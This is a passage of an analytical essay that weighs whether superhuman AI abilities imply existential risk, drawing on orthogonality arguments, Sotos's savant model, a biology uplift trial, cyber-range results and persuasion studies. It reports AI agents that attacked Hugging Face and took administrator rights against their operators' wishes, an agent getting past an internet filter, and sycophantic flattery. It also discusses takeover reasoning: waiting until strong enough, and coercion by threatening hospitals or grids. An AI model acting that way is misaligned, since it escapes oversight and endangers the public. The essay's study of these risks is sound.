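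Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that all intelligence can count as instrumental. A superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought may be false. If it means "increases suffering", the system can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

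Häggström also explains that such a system would rarely change its ultimate goal, because it can judge a new goal only by its present one. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

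Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a fixed ultimate goal. It would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them forced the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three claims are controversial in philosophy, and even if they were all true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

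Uncertainty about morality therefore lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order holds and would keep people safe, and a 10% risk of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%.

The argument can be restated using only one sense of "intelligence", which Legg and Hutter define as the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments. A system could have so much of this ability that people couldn't stop it from reaching its goals, and a system that capable could have goals that conflict with human survival. Both claims could be true even if the system can think about ethics, just as a con artist may be able to explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

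This repair weakens the conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that intelligent machines could have hostile goals and then reasoning as if such goals were likely. A car factory could paint its cars any color, but that doesn't tell us how many are pink. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon's post inviting critics to look for mistakes in the paper, claims only that a superintelligence "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. Showing that a smarter system is probably dangerous requires separate evidence about the goals that training tends to produce.

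Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

### Which tasks a dangerous system has to do well

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, largely avoids the dispute about the word "intelligence" by asking which tasks make a system dangerous. Bostrom had listed six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Benthall advises asking how hard it is to get better at each specific task, because statistics and computer science can provide much more definite answers about narrow tasks than about intelligence in general.

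His main target is the intelligence explosion, in which a system keeps making itself smarter until nobody can compete with it. Bostrom's model of this is

dI/dt = O / R.

In the equation dI/dt = O/R, I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, the system puts all of it into improving itself (so O = I), and R stays at 10. Intelligence then grows by about 10% a year and reaches about 148 after 50 years. But if improvements get harder to find as the system gets smarter, so that R = 10 × I, intelligence grows by only 0.1 a year and reaches 6 in the same time.

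Benthall argues that R probably does rise, at least for prediction, which both hacking and manipulation depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, and new data has to come from outside. So to predict better, a system will mainly need more chips and more data, and Benthall would rather have policymakers think about access to data than about runaway machines.

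These limits are real, but they may be a long way off. Exact calculation is impossible for most practical problems, so a system could find much better approximations before it reached a limit. Researchers also regularly change a model's starting assumptions by redesigning it, and some designs learn more from the same data. A system can also become dangerous without an intelligence explosion, since even in the slow example it ends up with six times the intelligence it started with.

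El Louadi (2025), a later skeptic, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sustained self-improvement had never happened in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good suggested it. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cited MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The best score rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025, although annual spending on research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

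AI has also taken on more of the work of developing AI since El Louadi wrote. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models, by the company's own measure. People still supervise that work and pay for the chips, so this isn't yet the autonomous intelligence explosion that Benthall argued against.

### Humans, chimpanzees and companies

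People most often argue that intelligence brings power by comparing humans with other apes. As Yudkowsky and Soares note on the If Anyone Builds It website, human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. Humans have built cities and rockets, while chimpanzees survive only where humans leave them enough forest. If a fairly modest change in the brain made such a difference, a modest step beyond humans might make a similar one.

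Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI would need an enormous lead to cause human extinction. They define superintelligent AI as so capable that no group of humans could compete with it in any area of practical importance, and they call this level of ability "plausibly overkill". In their book, though, they mostly use "superintelligent" interchangeably with "superhuman". The book's takeover story starts with AIs only slightly smarter than people.

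Grace disputes that individual intelligence made humans powerful. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because people who lived between Alice's time and his shared and accumulated discoveries, and because he can coordinate with millions of others. The important difference between humans and chimpanzees may therefore be that humans communicate better, in which case making an AI cleverer wouldn't produce a similar gain in power.

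Grace also warns against confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant scientists. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to outdo the whole project by itself.

However, Grace's best guess is that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which makes her argument much less reassuring. Unlike Alice, who had no library, a language model has absorbed a large part of one before anyone uses it. If shared knowledge and cooperation made humans powerful, AI systems are in a good position to become powerful too.

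Grace also objects that intelligence is only one advantage among many. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI may have little of any of them. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. A reader of her essay replies that such studies are weak evidence about people with much higher scores, who may include most of the very rich.

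Neither comparing elephants with gnats nor comparing people's incomes is a good test of whether intelligence brings power. Elephants and gnats rarely want the same thing, so an elephant gains nothing by ruling gnats. Humans and chimpanzees do compete for the same forests, and the chimpanzees lose. Income is also a poor measure of what unrestrained intelligence could achieve, because laws and consciences stop most clever people from taking what belongs to others. Grace's point that other advantages matter still holds, since a very intelligent AI with no money, rights or access would have to get them from somebody.

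Grace also applies the usual argument for AI risk to companies. They pursue goals, those goals don't match everyone else's, and together their employees can do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, companies would have destroyed humanity, yet people mostly keep them under some control. An obvious reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes, and that a company can't copy its best engineer. She answers that the argument then has to include these differences. The comparison is a good objection to premise 3 because it means that superhuman ability alone doesn't make something a threat to humanity.

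### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the distinction between capability and power central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use these two terms in place of "intelligence" and define power as the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant prisoner in a locked cell is more capable but far less powerful than a mediocre president with nuclear weapons. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep most of the control over advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of working with it and controlling it. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and that risks arise when somebody deploys the model.

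Critics doubt that people will stay in control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will be gradual to claiming that AI is a normal technology. She also thinks it is deeply wrong to treat AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A gradual change can still be hard to reverse. For example, a firm that hands its decisions to AI one department at a time may end up with nobody who could run it without AI.

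*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* finds a similar problem in an interview with Narayanan, who seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Those executives would still formally be in charge, but the AI advising them would have much of the real power.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but a system can use its capability to get power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights that nobody had given them. A smarter system is better at both getting access and using it, so limits on access have to get stronger as systems get more capable.

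Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reject the idea that smarter species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them probably smarter than plants. They say one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, overhunting or ruining the other's environment. In their view, AI is in no position to do any of these, because people provide its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to people.

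They expect a superintelligence to see that it needs people, much as people need plants for oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, power station and chip factory. People could intervene at each step towards such an economy.

The Devonian plants show that something can cause extinctions without being intelligent, but intelligence may still add danger. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but this doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge, just as a farmer depends on his cows but still decides where they live and when they die.

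An AI might also persuade people to build its power stations. Richards and colleagues would counter this with training and protective software, much as companies deal with phishing emails. That should help against familiar tricks, but a smarter system would be better at inventing new ones. The checkpoints also work only if people notice in time, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

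Still, Richards and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that AI will cause human extinction as long as it can't maintain its own hardware. Their reasoning doesn't cover smaller disasters. They accept that a flawed AI that is "not-so-intelligent" could kill millions of people, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

### Harms that need many abilities at once

Taking over the world would require skill in at least strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running a large organization. A system with uneven abilities might be superhuman at four of these and still fail because it is weak at the fifth.

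Suppose a future system has a probability of 0.8 of being good enough at each of these five abilities. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If any system good enough at one is good enough at all of them, the chance is 0.8. If developers have to sacrifice one ability to improve the others, the chance could even be zero, because each system might lack exactly one of the five, with each ability missing in a fifth of systems.

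Language models' test scores are strongly correlated, which supports the higher figure but doesn't show that any model is good enough for a takeover. If the chance that a model is good enough at persuasion were 0.1, the chance that it is good enough at all five abilities could not exceed 0.1, however strongly the abilities were correlated.

The trend version of the argument relies on a growing list of superhuman tasks, which is therefore little evidence about the danger of a takeover if a necessary ability is missing from the list. Such harms are limited by the ability furthest below the required level. A system that can attack any computer but can't keep a plan secret for a week may be a menace to companies without being able to take over a country.

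The same arithmetic shows how danger could grow suddenly. If the chance of having each of five independent abilities rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the chance of having all five rises from about 3% to 33% and then to 77%. With steady progress on separate skills, a takeover could therefore look nearly impossible for a long time and then quickly come to look plausible.

A system may also be able to work around a weakness by paying a person to do physical work, using a specialized program for engineering, or getting help from other AI systems. And more than one system will exist. If ten systems each had an independent 33% chance of being good enough at everything, the chance that at least one was good enough would be about 98%. Independence is unlikely, since the systems would probably share training methods and weaknesses, but the chance that at least one is good enough can still be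 much higher than the chance for a single system.

Skeptics also argue that a catastrophic takeover requires a system that both wants to take over and can. People are therefore safe if developers give AI goals that don't involve killing or enslaving everyone before it becomes able to conquer the planet. Since defeating all of humanity is extremely hard, systems that want to take over will probably appear before any that can succeed. Some of them will try too early and fail. People will then tighten security, monitor AI more closely and spend more on safety, which will make the next attempt harder.

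People who expect an AI catastrophe reply that after each failure somebody will build a more capable system, so early failures are weak evidence that later systems will fail. They add that a clever system might wait until it was strong enough to win. Skeptics answer that waiting is risky for the system too, because its developers may retrain it or a rival AI with different goals may get ahead. The argument then depends on whether defenses improve faster than AI does.

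The events of 2026 only partly support the skeptics. Although the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to take over, the attack was a clear warning, and investigators studied it in detail. But in September another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access, so two months of warning hadn't been enough to stop agents from getting around their limits. Many failures also cause real harm, even if people survive and learn from them.

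Most harms don't require the full set of abilities. Someone misusing an AI can supply the strategy and the persuasion, so the AI only has to provide the skill that person lacks.

### Smarter than anyone, or than everyone

"Smarter than people" can mean smarter than any one person or able to outmatch humanity as a whole. People who worry about AI sometimes call the second kind "overwhelming superintelligence", because "superintelligence" alone now also describes much weaker systems.

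The distance between surpassing the best human and surpassing humanity as a whole depends on the task. Grace imagines a mathematics problem at level 10, when the best human mathematicians can solve only level 9. If nobody can solve it alone, humanity may not be able to solve it either, in which case the first AI to solve it will have overtaken both. But building an atomic bomb took a huge amount of varied work, and a single mind slightly better than the best physicist could hardly have replaced 100,000 people.

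A single copy of a system slightly smarter than any person would be about as dangerous as an exceptionally gifted criminal or spy, so its intelligence alone wouldn't make it unusually dangerous. It could do severe harm if it got into the right computer, but the harm would have limited reach. The police, security companies and other AI systems could usually stop it, because they could put in far more work than it could put into escaping.

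However, a company that can run one such system can usually run thousands of copies, and 100,000 copies would match the headcount of the Manhattan Project. The copies would have the same blind spots, so they might accomplish less than 100,000 different experts, but they could work at all hours and share what they learned. Such a group would be more like a hostile intelligence agency than a lone criminal. It could attack many places at once, and stopping it would mean finding every copy.

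If a system could outmatch everyone together, people could no longer reverse its actions against its will. That makes premise 3 much more plausible, because even a small chance of bad goals would be serious. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance that such a system would kill everyone is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Their objection works against infinite losses and negligible probabilities, but 1% isn't negligible and eight billion deaths would be a finite loss. However, nobody knows whether 1% is anywhere near the right figure.

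Whether a system is overwhelming also depends on its opponents. Dictators have seized countries without being smarter than everyone in them, because their opponents were divided or reacted too late. An AI that humanity could defeat by cooperating might likewise win if governments delayed their response by arguing over who was to blame.

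## Danger from systems that are not generally intelligent

A system doesn't have to outmatch humanity to do great harm. The dangerous-skill version of the argument depends only on which tasks a system is superhuman at. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* compares a system with one dangerous skill to a toddler with a gun. It predicts that the first society-wide harms from AI will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

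In this comparison the gun does the killing, and somebody had to leave it within the toddler's reach.

### Savants and the systems they control

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, builds a theory of risk on this point. He calls a system a savant if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, so a pocket calculator and a program that predicts protein structures are both savants. (Schneider uses the word more loosely, for chatbots with uneven abilities.)

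He divides a threat into a central system, which makes the decisions, and the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. A superintelligence can't hurt anyone without peripheral systems, and an asteroid could end civilization without any intelligence. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done this if he had been living in Switzerland, without that apparatus.

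People already control several peripheral systems that could end civilization. Sotos argues that a malicious person with savant software can therefore do whatever a superintelligence could do with the same equipment, and do it sooner. For example, a superintelligence is by definition excellent at biotechnology, so software with that skill will exist no later than superintelligence does.

He also puts numbers on the risk. If N people or machines can each end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time until one of them does is

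ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median time until civilization ends is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that superintelligence matters little in a world where many people can already end civilization.

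But a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which he treats as equal to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to his 3,000 biologists would cut the median time until civilization ends from 231 years to about 13. It would make little difference only if the world were already extremely dangerous. Sotos thinks it may be, because about 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If he counted all of them, the median would be just under four years without the superintelligence and three years with it.

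If the world were as dangerous as Sotos estimated in August 2021, it would have had about a 40% chance of surviving to December 2026. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against his figure. A better objection is that publishing on genetic techniques doesn't show that someone can build a weapon, and Sotos calls this part of his case speculative.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the numbers. Guarding the dangerous equipment helps against malicious people now and would also help against a superintelligence later. Even a brilliant plan may need billions of doses of something that nobody has made yet, and people could stop the plan while the doses were being made.

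### Why "human level" is the wrong threshold

It's not clear that AI must match humans at everything before it can greatly speed up research, carry out a large cyberattack or threaten a takeover. These abilities could arrive at different times, and they matter more than when AI matches humans at everything. People often assume AI will become dangerous at that point, which is at best a proxy for when it gains abilities like these.

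AI abilities improve at different rates. When a system first becomes good enough at every skill that some harm requires, it will probably be far above human level at several of them and still worse than people at many skills the harm doesn't require. Anyone who waits for it to catch up on those other skills will notice the danger too late. A weakness is reassuring only if the harm depends on the missing ability. For example, GPT-5's trouble with counting ducks is little evidence of whether it could help a hacker.

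People can find it hard to tell which abilities a harm depends on, because they tend to list the ones they would use themselves. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition about positions than their opponents, but they made up for it by examining far more moves. Some superhuman Go programs had a weakness that let a good amateur beat them, yet they still won ordinary games against the best players. An expert might have said beforehand that no program with either weakness could win.

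Some dangers may also require AI to do more than match humans. An AI researcher exactly as good as a human one, at the same speed and cost, would speed up research no more than hiring one more person. Any dramatic effect would have to come from the ways AI already differs from people, such as being cheap to copy.

This argument shows that a system isn't safe just because it lacks general intelligence, but it doesn't establish that any particular harm needs only a few skills, and a takeover probably needs many at once.

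### Specialist tools and general models

"Not generally intelligent" covers both AlphaFold, which can do one thing, and a chatbot that can do thousands of things but falls short of a person in others. Hendrycks and colleagues define two dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
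- Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns, with many stages, against critical infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems.

Neither definition mentions general intelligence, but both require much more than one narrow skill. A program that designs a pathogen but leaves all the laboratory work to people isn't a Pandemic AI. A Cyberwarfare AI has to explore unfamiliar networks, change its plans and keep track of what it has done, which a hacking program as narrow as a chess engine could hardly do.

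Most of the evidence about dangerous skills comes from general models rather than specialist tools. In *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. So a general model's success in a cyber test shows that a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything, but it doesn't show that a specialist tool could be dangerous in the same way.

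If the institute is right, general ability is still a useful warning sign. A system may not need general intelligence to cause harm, but a developer who makes a model better at most things may also make it better at breaking into computers.

### Biology: a trial with novices

Sotos's argument depends on software increasing the number of people who can do dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a harmless version of this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists use in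 gene therapy.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success as a statistically significant difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

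Other measures favoured AI slightly. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

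If the same factor of 1.4 applied to Sotos's 3,000 biologists, it would raise their number to 4,200 and shorten the median from 231 years to 165. That is a serious increase in risk if his other assumptions hold, but much smaller than the increase he expects savant software to cause.

The trial also shows that high scores on written tests don't always translate into useful help in the laboratory. These models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but they often gave the novices wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a skilled person does the work.

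In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published a more alarming release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It says that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The second claim calls for caution, because five novices in the trial's control group completed the core tasks using only the internet.

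The trial by Hong and colleagues leaves the largest questions open. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and all of these models are now old. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to get. It also tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could spot the bad advice and use the rest.

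### Breaking into computers

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so a model doesn't need a person to do physical work for it. The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

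In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

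Later models did much better:

| Range | Model | Month of report (2026) | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
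| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to an attack on infrastructure because it centres on the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

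The institute designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the test with a security company, gave it stronger protection and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models received only an objective. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories and built their own tools. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

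The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Help Net Security adds that the network had automatic protection but no security team, that one important Windows defence was off, and that a setup error let the models reach internal systems too easily. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

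Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and Astra, the next model in the series, solved it every time. The poor result from mid-2025 models in the biology trial is therefore weak evidence about what models can do in biology at the end of 2026.

Some harm has already occurred outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. According to Engadget, an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-written scam email to a complete attack, so these incidents are weaker evidence than the tests of what AI can do on its own.

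### Persuasion

The best comparison with top human performers is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

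The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's, not even the debaters who came back after coaching. This clearly supports premise 1 on the stated measure, though the study didn't include experienced politicians or salespeople.

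The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true. Speed produced superhuman influence here, though it seemed a shallow kind of superiority when the task was drawing pictures.

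The advantage extended to raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation with the AI, the average opinion across all voters would move by about 0.6 points immediately afterwards and 0.1 points months later. That could matter in a very close vote, but it is far from controlling what the public thinks. It would also be difficult to get millions of people to chat about policy for 14 minutes without paying them.

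Averages can hide severe harm to individuals. GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, and Transformer says this may have played a significant role in several suicides. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every day for months, which is very different from a single conversation with a stranger.

### Generated images

Image generators are the clearest example of specialist tools that already do harm. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about US$25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, boys used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11. The same year, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and US share prices dipped for a few minutes until officials said there had been no explosion.

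The harm to the girls in Almendralejo was severe, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of such a picture. But each fake usually has limited reach, because it has to deceive or humiliate its own victims. A virus, by contrast, spreads from person to person without further work by whoever released it, and some malicious software spreads between computers the same way. Fraudsters who want a thousand times as many victims have to run something like a thousand times as many frauds. AI makes each fraud cheaper, so the total can become enormous, but people have time to notice the pattern and change their habits. For example, a company can require a phone call to a known number before it sends any large payment.

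A fake image might contribute to a catastrophe if, during a crisis, it convinced a government that a nuclear attack had begun. In Sotos's terms, the danger would then come mostly from the weapons, and the best protection would be to stop anyone from launching them because of an image.

### From skill to harm

An attack needs more than skill. Suppose that, of the people who want to carry out an attack, 1% have the skill, 10% can get the materials and 10% can get past the defences. If these are independent, one in 10,000 can do it. An AI that gave all of them the skill would raise this to one in 100. But if half of them already had the skill, the same AI would only double the number who could do it. Superhuman skill adds most to the danger when lack of skill was the main thing stopping attackers.

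In biology, the need for materials and practical experience still holds people back, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models did little to change this for beginners. Much less holds people back in cyberattacks, because the materials cost $168 and the model does the practical work.

Limited access to the models makes misuse harder, but not permanently. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that testers at the AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, but could get around every system's protections to some extent. People can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. The institute found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautions that open models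 may not repeat the latest jumps in ability. Even so, keeping a dangerous model private may give defenders only a few months to prepare.

Defenders can use the same skills. A model that finds a hole in a network can show the network's owner what to repair, and software companies can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Sotos thinks defence is much harder in biology, because a microbe can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, and a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. This makes a biological savant more worrying than an equally skilled hacking tool, even though the evidence of AI's ability is much stronger for hacking.

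Sotos also assumes that a person can supply whatever a savant lacks, which is reasonable for planning and memory. For example, a thief with a code-breaking calculator only has to remember which messages to steal. But he also assumes that a person with a savant is at least human-level in every domain and superhuman in the savant's. The biology trial counts against this, since models that outscored experts on written tests didn't turn beginners into experts. A person who can't judge a model's advice may get little from it.

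Agents reduce this problem because they need much less from the person. In Zero Energy, people supplied only the goal of the attack. A criminal with such an agent wouldn't have to understand its methods, and most people who would like to rob a bank don't know how.

### Misuse or loss of control

The dangerous-skill version gives reason to fear accidents as well as misuse. For example, software that controls a power station could make a bad decision faster than people can react. But a specialist tool such as the codebreaking calculator can't escape its owner's control, because it has no goals and does nothing between calculations. Transformer concludes that loss of control, unlike misuse, depends on AGI.

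That claim is too strong for general models with a dangerous skill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted against their operators' wishes, although they were well below human level at much else. A model that can break into a protected network may also be able to break out of one, which makes mistakes about its goals more dangerous. The cyber tests don't show that a model would attack without being told to, since the institute told the models to attack. Persuasion adds a similar risk if the people who check an AI system have to rely on what it tells them.

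A permanent escape would require more, including secrecy and planning over months, but the system might not have to match people at everything. For example, it might gain a great deal of bargaining power from cyberattacks alone if it could credibly threaten to shut down a country's hospitals or power grid. Nobody knows the smallest set of abilities that would be enough, so a system's failure to match people at everything is poor evidence that it is safe.
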